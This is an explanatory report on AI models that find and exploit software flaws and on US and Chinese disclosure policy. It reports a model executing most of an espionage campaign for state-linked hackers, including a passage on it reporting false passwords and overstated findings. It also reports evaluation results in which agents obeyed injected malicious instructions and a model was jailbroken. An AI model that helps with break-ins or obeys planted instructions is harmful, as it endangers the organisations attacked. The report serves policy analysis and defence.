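# AI models that find and exploit software flaws, and how the United States and China have responded

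## How software flaws are found, exploited and reported in the United States and China

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone make it do something its owner did not intend. Finding a serious one used to take a skilled person weeks or months. By late 2026, frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, could do much of this work unaided and could then write an attack that used the flaw to break in. This helps both the companies that repair software and the criminals and intelligence services that break into it.

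In response to AI models that can find and exploit software flaws, the US government has focused on who gets access to the strongest models, at home and abroad. Chinese companies have built their own bug-finding systems and published capable models that anyone can download. Both governments already had procedures for handling newly found flaws, based on different ideas about who should be told first.

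### One flaw, from discovery to installation

WordPress is free software that runs a large share of the world's websites. In the summer of 2026 the security firm Searchlight Cyber found a way to take over an ordinary WordPress site from outside, named it wp2shell, and told the WordPress developers privately.

The name covers two flaws. One is an SQL injection, a common error in which text from a visitor reaches the site's database as a command. The other is a mix-up in how WordPress directs requests that arrive in batches. According to Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026), WordPress 6.8 had only the injection flaw, which did not allow the full takeover on its own. Versions 6.9 and 7.0 had both, so an outsider could combine them to run any code on the server. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability. Many exploits, like this one, combine flaws that would each do less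 damage alone.

At this stage wp2shell was a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed. WordPress released a patch, a corrected version of the faulty code, on 17 July 2026. But a patch protects a machine only once someone installs it. In UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026), the security operations centre at the University of Texas at Austin reported that attackers were trying the exploit about an hour and a half after the release, before most administrators had read the warning. Searchlight Cyber's paying customers had known about the flaw for more than two days by then, but everyone else could learn of it only when the attackers did.

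Releasing a patch also helps attackers, because anyone can compare the old code with the new, and the lines that changed show roughly where the flaw is. An attacker then only has to work out how to reach the flaw, instead of searching a whole program without knowing whether it has one. Meanwhile, defenders have to identify where the software is running, test the update, and schedule a restart of their systems.

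Installing a fix on every affected system can be difficult. In December 2021, a flaw became public in Log4j, a free component that many programs use to record events. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel the US government set up to study major incidents, found that many companies could not quickly tell which of their systems contained it. In its *CSRB Log4J Key Findings and Recommendations Summary*, the board expected unpatched copies to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer.

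Attackers in general move quickly. Coker (2026), in *Chinese Threat Actors Weaponize New Vulnerabilities in Under a Day*, reported that 88% of the vulnerabilities exploited in the first half of 2026 came under attack within 48 hours of disclosure. The share of all new flaws attacked that quickly is much lower, because most flaws are never exploited. But an organisation that installs updates once a month will be late for nearly all the flaws that attackers do exploit.

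Attackers sometimes exploit a flaw before a patch is available. On 28 April 2026 the maker of cPanel, a control panel that web-hosting companies use to run their servers, fixed a flaw that let intruders get past the login. Attackers may have been using it since 23 February, according to webhosting.today's *The cPanel zero day was active for 64 days before anyone knew* (2026). The company says in cPanel's *CVE-2026-41940* (2026) that it released updates about 28 hours after confirming a report it could reproduce. An industry source told webhosting.today that cPanel had received a report about two weeks earlier and had at first replied that nothing was wrong. These accounts can both be true, since the company counts the 28 hours from when it confirmed the flaw. The company also says that over 98% of servers now run a fixed version, but updating a server does not undo an earlier break-in.

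### Why the same search serves both sides

People who want to repair a program and people who want to break into it start with the same work. Both read the code for mistakes, feed the program strange inputs, watch for crashes and try to find out whether an attacker could exploit any crash. A conscientious researcher usually writes a working demonstration of the flaw, because software makers receive many false alarms and prioritize flaws that have been proven. That demonstration is an exploit, or close to it, so the difference between the two groups is whom they tell about the flaw.

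Tools that automatically find, exploit and patch flaws also have both offensive and defensive uses, as the China analyst Dakota Cary pointed out in *Robot Hacking Games* (2021), a study of government-backed Chinese contests for such tools. A mature version would let defenders fix flaws as fast as they found them, but that is far from certain. Once a flaw is found, the maker still has to write a sound fix and millions of users have to install it, while an attacker can succeed with one flaw and one user who is slow to install the fix. Defenders do have the advantage of being able to search their code before they release it.

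An AI developer that wants its model to help defenders and not attackers has a few ways to control how it is used, depending on how it releases the model. People can reach a closed model only through its developer's service, so the developer sees their requests and can refuse them, close an account or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, the numerical values that training produced. Anyone can then download, run and alter the model, and nobody can recall it. There are still good reasons to want an open-weight model. For example, a hospital or a ministry can use one to check its own code without sending that code to a foreign company.

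Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that developers use to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Anyone who downloads a copy of a model can run it without the filters and retrain it until it no longer refuses. Someone who wants harmful help from a closed model has to try a jailbreak, which is a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards. They may claim to have permission to test a network, or split an attack into steps that each look harmless. Security testers make similar requests in their normal work, so a filter strict enough to block attackers will also hinder legitimate work. A developer that does not trust its safeguards can decide not to release a model to the public, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

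To find out what a model can do before anyone misuses it, testers put it in a cyber range, a simulated computer network that it can attack safely. They give it a foothold and record how close it comes to controlling the whole network. Many ranges have no defenders watching for intruders, and some contain weaknesses that the designers planted. Success in a range is therefore weaker evidence of a model's ability than a break-in at a well-run company would be, though many real networks are not well run.

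### The American routine

Seven government bodies come up again and again in the two countries' dealings with flaws and with AI models.

| Body | Country | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency (NSA) | US | Collects foreign communications and protects military and intelligence networks |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | US | Helps civilian agencies and operators of vital services to defend their networks |
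| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | US | Tests AI models for the Commerce Department and works with their developers |
| Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) | US | Writes and enforces export controls, also for the Commerce Department |
| Ministry of State Security (MSS) | China | Runs civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence, including hacking abroad |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | China | Regulates the internet and coordinates policy on network security |
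| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | China | Regulates the telecoms and technology industries, and receives reports of flaws |

In the United States, a private person who finds a flaw does not have to report it to the government. Finders customarily follow coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the maker in confidence, give it time to prepare a patch (90 days is common), and publish the details once the patch is out. Some makers pay a reward. Without the threat of publication, a maker could go years without acting on a report, as some used to do. Makers have their own reason to like coordinated disclosure, and Microsoft's *A shared responsibility* (2026) presents it as a way to protect customers.

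A publicly known flaw usually gets a number in a catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, or CVE, so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. In *Sleight of hand*, a study of how China collects vulnerabilities, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) counted nearly three hundred organisations that can issue these numbers, most of them outside government. No one can compel a researcher or a company to report a flaw to any of them, and the government sees only part of what people find.

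Private reporting also fails when someone leaks the details. In August 2026, researchers at a Californian security company used an OpenAI model to find a critical flaw in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, according to InternetUA's *ШІ змінює правила кібербезпеки* (2026). They told the PHP developers, who began work on a fix, but details got out before it was ready. The developers released their patches on 21 October, and within a day the cloud company Cloudflare reported millions of hacking attempts, according to *Millions of hacking attempts as companies, governments rush to patch PHP flaws* (2026). Banks, railways and tax offices from Tokyo to Helsinki had taken services offline.

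American agencies also find and buy flaws themselves. They decide whether to disclose them through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017. An agency that obtains a flaw that is new and not publicly known submits it to the NSA, which acts as secretariat, and recommends either telling the software's maker or keeping the flaw secret. The NSA passes the submission to a board that includes the intelligence agencies and the departments of State, Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security. The board considers how many people use the software, how likely a rival is to find the same flaw, and how much harm it could do. It weighs these against what spies or police could gain from using the flaw, and also considers the damage to American companies and alliances if the secret came out.

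If the board decides to disclose a flaw, the agency normally informs the maker within seven working days. If the board decides to keep the flaw secret, it reviews that decision every year. The charter presumes in favour of disclosure, but there is a large exception. A flaw can stay outside the process if an agency bought it under a contract that forbids sharing it, or received it from a foreign partner on the same terms.

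Critics compare the practice to stockpiling weapons and cite a flaw in Microsoft Windows that the NSA kept secret for years, until someone stole the exploit and published it in April 2017. Microsoft had released a patch the month before, but many organisations had not installed it by May, when the WannaCry attack used the NSA's exploit to lock computers around the world, including those of British hospitals. The number of flaws the agencies hold today is secret. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported that they disclosed 39 in the 2023 fiscal year but gave no figure for the ones they kept.

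### China's 2021 rules

China also relied on voluntary reports until 2021, but official attitudes had already hardened. In 2017 the police ministry stopped Chinese experts from travelling to foreign hacking contests, where competitors demonstrate new flaws for prize money and the software's makers then fix them. Cary and Del Rosso quote the head of Qihoo 360, one of the country's largest security companies, who called flaws "important strategic resources" that should stay in China.

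On 12 July 2021 the CAC, the MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security (the police ministry) jointly issued the Provisions on the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products, which took effect on 1 September. Two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, Duan and Xie (2021), in *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, set out who owes what:

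- A company that provides hardware or software must check and repair any flaw it learns of in its own products, and must file it with an MIIT platform within two days. If it refuses to correct a breach, or the breach has severe consequences, the fine runs from 50,000 to 500,000 yuan.
- People who look for flaws in other companies' products may not publish them before the maker has a fix. If they think early publication is necessary, they must assess the matter with the maker and report to the MIIT and the police ministry, which decide.
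- They may not publish tools made for attacks, exaggerate a danger, or publish a flaw without the remedy. During major national events they need the police ministry's approval to publish at all.
- They may not give an undisclosed flaw to anyone abroad except the maker of the product.

Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, still list the provisions among the laws in force.

According to Duan and Xie, the two-day reporting duty applies only to the product's maker, and the provisions encourage but do not require others, including researchers, to file reports with the state's databases. Many accounts describe a broader duty. The American security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits* (2021) that anyone in China who finds a vulnerability must tell the government, and SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm's AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons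 to Claude Mythos* describes the law in similar terms.

In practice the difference may be small. A researcher who wants a flaw fixed has to tell the maker, and a maker that does business in China then has two days to tell the MIIT. Cary and Del Rosso accept that the rules put no express duty on independent researchers, but still conclude that they lead to near-total collection of the flaws found in China. The argument seems right to me for companies with Chinese operations, but it is weaker for a foreign maker that has none.

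The Log4j flaw was such a case. An engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported it on 24 November 2021 to the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that maintains the component. According to CBS News, the Chinese government later told the Cyber Safety Review Board that Alibaba informed the MIIT on 13 December, 19 days after telling Apache. By then attackers around the world were exploiting the flaw. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Chinese authorities suspend deal with Alibaba for failing to report Log4j flaw*. Log4j was not Alibaba's product, so on the narrow reading the company had broken no rule. Other Chinese firms could still conclude from the suspension that the ministry expects them to report flaws in products they don't make.

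China's rules can also conflict with American ones for multinational companies. Linklaters' *US China tech between an IT rock and a hard place* explains that BIS controls may require a company to get an export licence before sharing information about a flaw, while its Chinese subsidiary must hand that information over within two days.

### Do the reports reach the Ministry of State Security?

The documented route begins with the MIIT, which the provisions require to share the reports it receives with the police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, China's national team for responding to computer emergencies. CNCERT/CC runs a vulnerability database and gives partner organisations access to it. Cary and Del Rosso found that these partners included the Beijing office of an MSS bureau and a contractor to the Chinese military. Cary told The World (2024) that an American equivalent would be requiring every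 company to report its flaws to CISA, with the CIA and the NSA then working with CISA on the database.

The MSS also has its own database, which predates the 2021 rules and had 151 security companies signed up as suppliers by 2023. Cary and Del Rosso estimate that these companies deliver at least 1,955 vulnerabilities a year, 141 of them critical. This is a contractual minimum based on the companies' quotas, and nobody has counted the actual deliveries. The ministry's use of the vulnerabilities is better documented for an earlier period. The Strategist's *How China is using network vulnerabilities to boost its cyber capabilities* recounts that in 2017 the security company Recorded Future found signs that the database held back serious flaws while the ministry assessed their use for spying. Recorded Future later found that publication dates in the database had been altered to hide this.

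There is less evidence about the 2021 rules themselves. Microsoft wrote in 2022 that Chinese groups' growing use of zero-days "likely reflects" the first full year of mandatory reporting, a claim that The Record's *Microsoft accuses China of abusing vulnerability disclosure requirements* covers in detail. But that is only one year of data, and Chinese hackers were already good at finding zero-days before the rules. In the Log4j case, the Cyber Safety Review Board found no evidence that China had exploited advance knowledge of the flaw, though the Chinese government was told about it late and had little chance to do so. The government's access to reported flaws is well established and its motive for exploiting them is obvious, but neither Microsoft nor Cary and Del Rosso trace a particular flaw from an MIIT filing to a break-in.

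Microsoft acted on the suspicion anyway in August 2025, when it stopped giving early technical details of flaws in its software to companies in countries that require them to report vulnerabilities to the government (FDD, 2025).

Beijing has said little in reply, and its Foreign Ministry did not answer The Record's questions about Microsoft's claims. The provisions' stated purpose is to prevent network security risks. Chinese bodies prefer to criticize Washington. The Cyber Security Association of China, for example, has accused US intelligence agencies of using a Microsoft zero-day against a Chinese military enterprise, according to Ammon News' *China accuses US of exploiting Microsoft zero-day in cyberattack*. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process makes it hard for Washington to object to the practice itself. The American complaint has to be about scale and compulsion, since the US process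 covers flaws that agencies obtain for themselves, while China's rules also cover flaws that private companies find in their own products.

Cary and Del Rosso concede that China's system could help defenders. If security companies can see the reports in the MIIT database, which the two could not confirm, those companies could learn to detect an attack before any patch exists. The writer Chang Che doubts that central control will serve China well once AI makes flaws plentiful. According to InternetUA's summary, Che argues that a secret flaw loses value when a rival's model can find it next week, and that the advantage passes to whoever repairs faster. The PHP emergency allowed an early comparison of repair speed. By 27 October, six days after the patches came out, the security firm Bitsight had found fixed versions on only 26.2% of the vulnerable American machines it was tracking and 3.8%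 of the Chinese ones, according to EconoTimes' *Bitsight Finds China Patched Fewer PHP Hosts Than the U.S* (2026). The comparison covers one week and one piece of software, and the reporting rules may have nothing to do with the difference.

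## AI hacking and government policy before April 2026

Until April 2026, when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public, most specialists expected language models to help skilled people do familiar work faster. Models had found serious software flaws, but mostly in systems where researchers had combined them with older tools. In the best-known attack that used a model, people still approved the major steps.

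AI models were quickly getting better at hacking. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told Congress in December 2025 that models had failed most basic hacking tasks two years earlier. He said they began to complete these tasks reliably in 2024 and beat people in some head-to-head competitions in 2025. His testimony is printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

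### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The largest public test of the period was a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Teams had two years to build systems that could find and repair flaws in open-source software without human intervention. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final in August 2025. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, later studied the final using the systems' code, the organisers' database and discussions with the teams. Many of these researchers work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team.

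Each system ran for about 143 hours, with $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. The organisers planted flaws in real C and Java programs, such as the network analyser Wireshark. They wrote most of the flaws by hand, modelling them on old ones, so that a model could not recall the answer from its training data. A system earned up to two points for proving a flaw existed with an input that made the program crash or misbehave, and up to six for a patch that removed the flaw and left the program working. Late answers earned less, and a system that submitted many wrong ones lost points.

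In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, seven systems looked for 63 flaws that the organisers had planted. Together they found 54 (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Systems at the semifinal a year earlier found 37% and patched 25%. The finalists also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted, and produced 11 patches for them.

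DARPA put the cost at about $152 per task and noted that companies pay outside researchers from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars for a reported flaw. The comparison makes the AI systems look cheaper than they were, because a task is not the same as a flaw. In DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, a task is any successful submission, which could be a patch or a correct verdict on someone else's bug report, and several teams could score for the same flaw. The teams spent $359,000 in all and found 72 different flaws. That is about $5,000 per flaw, patches included, which is still cheap for a serious flaw.

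The language models' contribution to this is harder to determine. The main older method is fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of altered inputs until one crashes it. Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the planted flaws after the contest and found 34 of the 63. It found 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs, where an input often has to follow strict rules before the program will process it. Most of the finalists' systems found flaws that the fuzzer missed, thanks to the models' reasoning. They also missed some that the fuzzer found, often because the systems had broken down.

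Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points to the runner-up's 219.4, largely because its system kept running after the second- and third-place systems had stopped. Another finalist produced over 1,200 proofs of a single flaw and then crashed. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a system that reliably applied only the basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

The contest did not require teams to turn a crash into a break-in, so it tested only part of what an attacker needs to do. Its results for defence carried over fairly well outside the competition. DARPA offered the finalists another $1.4 million to use their systems on important open-source projects, and by March 2026 the teams had found 83 more flaws, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

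### Google's Big Sleep

Google DeepMind built Big Sleep with Project Zero, Google's team for finding software flaws. Big Sleep is an AI agent, a model that can use software tools and work through a task in many steps. In October 2024, it found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a database engine used in many phones and browsers.

Google Project Zero (2024) showed the agent recent changes to SQLite's code and asked whether related mistakes remained elsewhere, rather than asking it to search the whole program. This is easier for a model because it starts from a definite suspicion. Human attackers use the same method, because where a programmer has made one mistake, there is often another like it.

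SQLite normally identifies a column in a table by a number that is zero or higher, but it uses −1 to mean the row's own identifier. One function mistakenly treated −1 like any other column number and wrote data outside the memory set aside for it. The agent read the code and tried a test, which failed because it needed a missing component. The agent then switched to another SQLite feature and wrote a one-line query that crashed the program. The developers fixed the flaw the same day, before it reached an official release.

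Project Zero then spent 150 hours of processor time looking for the same flaw with a fuzzer and did not find it. The team still thought a fuzzer designed for the target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep. The usual fuzzing set-ups for SQLite had left out the relevant feature or tested an older copy of the code.

Google was less cautious by the following summer. In *A summer of security* (2025), Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, said that Big Sleep had found a second SQLite flaw, one known only to attackers, after Google's threat analysts supplied intelligence about it. He believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit a flaw. Google refused SecurityWeek's request for technical details, according to *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability* (2025), and the publication could find no reports of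 attackers ever exploiting an SQLite flaw. The flaw Big Sleep found was real and SQLite's developers patched it, but only Google has said that attackers tried to exploit it.

In August 2025 Google announced Big Sleep's first public batch of 20 flaws, many of them in the video library FFmpeg and the image editor ImageMagick, according to Dataconomy's *Google unveils Big Sleep AI for vulnerability detection* (2025). After receiving a report about code for a 1995 video game, FFmpeg's maintainers objected that one of the world's richest companies was using AI to find obscure bugs and leaving volunteers to fix them, according to *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"* (Rudra, 2025).

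### The espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into companies and government agencies. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), describes what the company believed was the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale". Anthropic had noticed the activity in mid-September, within two weeks of the first confirmed hostile act. It spent the next ten days closing accounts, warning targets and working with the authorities.

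The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries, and broke into a few of them.

People chose the targets. Claude then surveyed each target's network, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and tested it, using mostly free tools that security professionals also use. The operators stepped in at three points: before the break-in, before Claude used stolen passwords to go deeper into a network, and before the group decided which data to take. In one sequence that Anthropic described, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the results. In another, Claude searched a database for 2 to 6 hours and the person spent 5 to 20 minutes.

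Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that this was like having a ten-person team under one operator, and called the estimate preliminary. The percentage measures effort, so it gives little weight to a two-minute decision to break into a ministry. The committee's Republican leaders used a more modest description, "partially autonomous", in the committee's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025). James Corera of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute also thought that key parts of the operation still relied on people, according to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times article.

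Much of what Claude produced was wrong. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check everything. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, an article republished by the University of Melbourne, suggested that this may explain why so few of the break-ins succeeded. Graham also testified that the campaign had used no fundamentally new techniques. Claude allowed the group to work faster and on many targets at once.

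Security researchers quickly criticized Anthropic's account. Their most substantial complaint was that the company had published no indicators of compromise, the internet addresses, file fingerprints and other traces that let defenders check whether the same intruder has been in their systems. Kevin Beaumont made this complaint, according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, as did several researchers quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. Anthropic also did not name the targets or explain how it had identified the hackers. Graham told Congress the following month that Anthropic had shared technical indicators with partners, including other AI developers. That may have protected the partners' customers, but it did not let independent researchers verify Anthropic's account.

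Others doubted that the model could have done so much. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, as refusing to believe that attackers could make models "jump through hoops that nobody else can". He complained that ordinary users did not get what they asked for 90% of the time.

Some critics questioned Anthropic's motives. The researcher Daniel Card called the announcement a "marketing stunt". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of frightening people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. LeCun also had an interest in the matter, since Meta published open-weight models.

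Other companies had also reported that China-linked hackers were using AI. The Stack noted that the security firm Volexity had reached that conclusion about another group in October 2025 and had published its technical evidence. OpenAI had reported similar misuse of its own models. But the 80–90% figure and the link to the Chinese state came from Anthropic alone, which held the records of what the attackers had asked Claude to do. The company seems unlikely to have made up the campaign, because it repeated the main claims under oath and an invented account would probably have described more successful attackers and fewer false passwords. The degree of autonomy is much less certain, because it depends on how Anthropic measured it.

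Beijing rejected the accusation the next day. At a briefing, spokesperson Lin Jian said he did not know the specifics but called the accusation groundless and unsupported by evidence (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025*, 2025). He said China opposes hacking and fights it under the law, and he rejected "vilification and smears under the pretext of cybersecurity". Beijing usually responds to hacking allegations in similar terms, but this time some Western researchers were also asking for the evidence.

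### Washington's hands-off policy

The campaign took place while the US government was removing rules on AI. The Biden administration had issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in its last days. The rule would have required licences to export advanced AI chips to much of the world and capped how many most countries could buy. It would also have required licences, for the first time, to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, though open-weight models were exempt.

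The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, days before companies had to start complying. The Commerce Department argued that the rule "would have stifled American innovation" and loaded companies with new requirements (quoted in Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, 2026). President Trump had already revoked a Biden order that required developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government. Officials believed that the United States would stay ahead of China if its companies could build quickly and sell widely, and that limiting sales to friendly countries would drive those countries to Chinese suppliers.

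At the December hearing, Anthropic's Graham asked Congress to write government testing of models into law, and warned that if advanced chips reached China, its companies could train models that were better at hacking than America's best. Shri Thanedar, a senior Democrat on the committee, attacked Trump's recent decision to let Nvidia sell advanced AI chips to China. The debate in Congress was still mostly about chips, and few people were yet proposing to control who could use a finished model.

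CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had no power to hold back an American model. It did have instructions from the White House to evaluate Chinese ones, and on 30 September 2025 it published its assessment of DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer of open-weight models. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. The main findings appear in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from CAISI's parent agency:

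- The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
- One American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance. This was GPT-5 mini, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).
- Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to obey malicious instructions that testers had slipped into their work. In simulations, they sent fraudulent emails and gave away passwords.
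- With a common jailbreak, the same model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick took the results as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The evaluation does support warning businesses about building agents on these models. But CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights, so the jailbreak test did not include any filters DeepSeek might use on its own service. Attackers can retrain an open-weight model anyway, so the result that mattered for them was the gap in cyber skill, which was bound to change with each new model. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 in 2026, NIST called it the most capable Chinese model to date, though OpenAI's GPT-5.5 still scored more than twice as high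 on the cyber benchmark.

The government had no rule on who could use American models, so the companies that made them set their own. Anthropic had never offered Claude in China, but Chinese companies could get it through subsidiaries in other countries. In September 2025 it barred any organisation, anywhere in the world, that was more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in countries where it does not sell Claude. Anthropic argued that Beijing could compel Chinese-owned companies to hand over data or help its intelligence services. It also worried that they would use Claude to improve their own models through distillation, or training one model on another's outputs.

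The ban could work against a subsidiary with a known owner and a reputation to protect, but it was unlikely to stop spies, who do not give their real employer when they open an account. Anthropic detected the espionage group that same month by monitoring how it used Claude.

Despite Anthropic's views on China, the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) designated the company a supply chain risk in February 2026. The label is meant to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of military systems and is usually associated with foreign adversaries. The dispute arose because Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the department insisted on being free to use it for any lawful purpose. Two months later, the government's cyber defenders badly wanted to use one of Anthropic's models.

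### Registration and security review in China

China had compulsory rules for AI services, though they were not mainly about hacking. In July 2023, China's internet regulator, the CAC, and six other bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect that August. The measures require companies offering the public in mainland China a service that could influence public opinion to carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities. In practice, this covers almost any public chatbot, and companies must do both before launch. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the process.

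A technical document from February 2024 set out what the review should cover. It listed 31 risks, starting with content that threatens state power or national unity, followed by discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of privacy. Companies had to check samples of their training data for illegal material and test the finished model with a bank of at least 2,000 questions. At least 90% of the sampled answers had to be acceptable. In a separate test, the model had to refuse at least 95% of the questions on a forbidden list and no more than 5% of the harmless ones, so a company could not pass by making its chatbot refuse everything.

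The same document told companies to pay attention to the risk of people using models to write malicious software, but set no test or pass mark for this. A model could therefore pass the review without anyone measuring how well it could find or exploit flaws.

The measures also do not apply to organisations that develop or use AI without offering it to the public in China. A security company could build a bug-finding system for its own staor a government client without registering it under them. A foreigner who downloaded a Chinese model's weights and ran them abroad was also outside the CAC's reach.

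## Claude Mythos Preview and its restricted release in April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could find unknown flaws in widely used software and write working attacks on them, mostly without human help. Anthropic gave access only to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their code before other developers released models with similar abilities.

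Anthropic worried more about Mythos Preview's skill at exploiting flaws than about its skill at finding them. In March it had written that Claude Opus 4.6, then its best model, was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. That gap favoured defenders, who need to find flaws but rarely need a polished attack. Mythos Preview closed much of the gap. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names the model's ability to build complete attacks as one of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting its release.

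US regulators quickly called in the heads of the largest Wall Street banks to discuss the model, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a blog post by the security vendor Adaptive Security. Anthropic was already talking to the US government about what the model could do in attack and defence. US policymakers, who had been arguing mostly about chips, now also had to consider who should be able to use a finished model. For the moment, Anthropic was making that decision, although the Department of War had labelled it a supply chain risk.

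### How the model searches for flaws

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple set-up. Researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated environment with no internet connection, start Anthropic's programming agent there, and give it a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability.

The model first rates every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that handles data from the internet or checks users' identities gets a 5. Many copies of the model then work in parallel, starting with the highest-rated files. Each copy focuses on a different file, because otherwise the copies would find the same flaw hundreds of times.

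A copy of Mythos Preview reads the code for possible flaws and runs the program to test for them. It repeats this as needed, sometimes with a debugger, then either reports that it found nothing or describes a flaw and provides a demonstration of it. Another copy reads the report and assesses whether the flaw is real and significant. Anthropic's staff sort the results, and outside professionals check the most serious ones before the software's maintainers hear about them.

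Memory errors are the easiest flaws to confirm. They occur when a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it, and a standard testing tool detects this as it happens, so it is clear whether a demonstration of the flaw works. Logic errors are harder to confirm because the checker has to know what the program was supposed to do. If a login page lets in someone without a password, for example, a testing tool would not recognize that as forbidden. Mythos Preview also found many logic errors, but Anthropic had no comparable way to verify them automatically.

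### What Anthropic measured

The clearest comparison between Mythos Preview and an earlier model, Opus 4.6, used the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the programs inside web pages, and Mozilla had patched them. Anthropic tested how often each model could turn those flaws into working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic reran the experiment, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and got partway another 29 times. Because the flaws were already known, the test measured only the ability to exploit them. A real attacker would still have to get past the browser's other defences.

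Anthropic also ran its models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects, and graded the worst crash they caused on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once. Mythos Preview reached the fifth level, complete control of the program, on ten fully patched targets. Even this low success rate is useful to attackers, because they can make thousands of attempts and need only one to work.

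The oldest flaw Anthropic reported was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The code that tracks which pieces of a message have arrived compared numbers in a way that fails when they are extremely far apart. An attacker could crash the machine by sending a number that the code treated as both too low and too high. Anthropic searched OpenBSD about a thousand times, at a total cost of less than $20,000, and also found several dozen other problems. The search that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which search it would be.

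A 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, was more dangerous. FreeBSD's file-sharing service copied incoming data into a space that was too small, which let an outsider take over the server without a password. Mythos Preview found the flaw and wrote the whole exploit after a single request. An independent company had shown that Opus 4.6 could also exploit the flaw, but only with human guidance. Mythos Preview also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video library FFmpeg, which Anthropic thought would be hard to exploit. Automated tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the problem.

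Claude Mythos Preview found flaws in Linux that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not turned any of them into a working remote attack, because Linux has several layers of defence. It did better at attacks that let someone with an ordinary account take over the whole machine, and in nearly a dozen cases it built one by combining two to four flaws.

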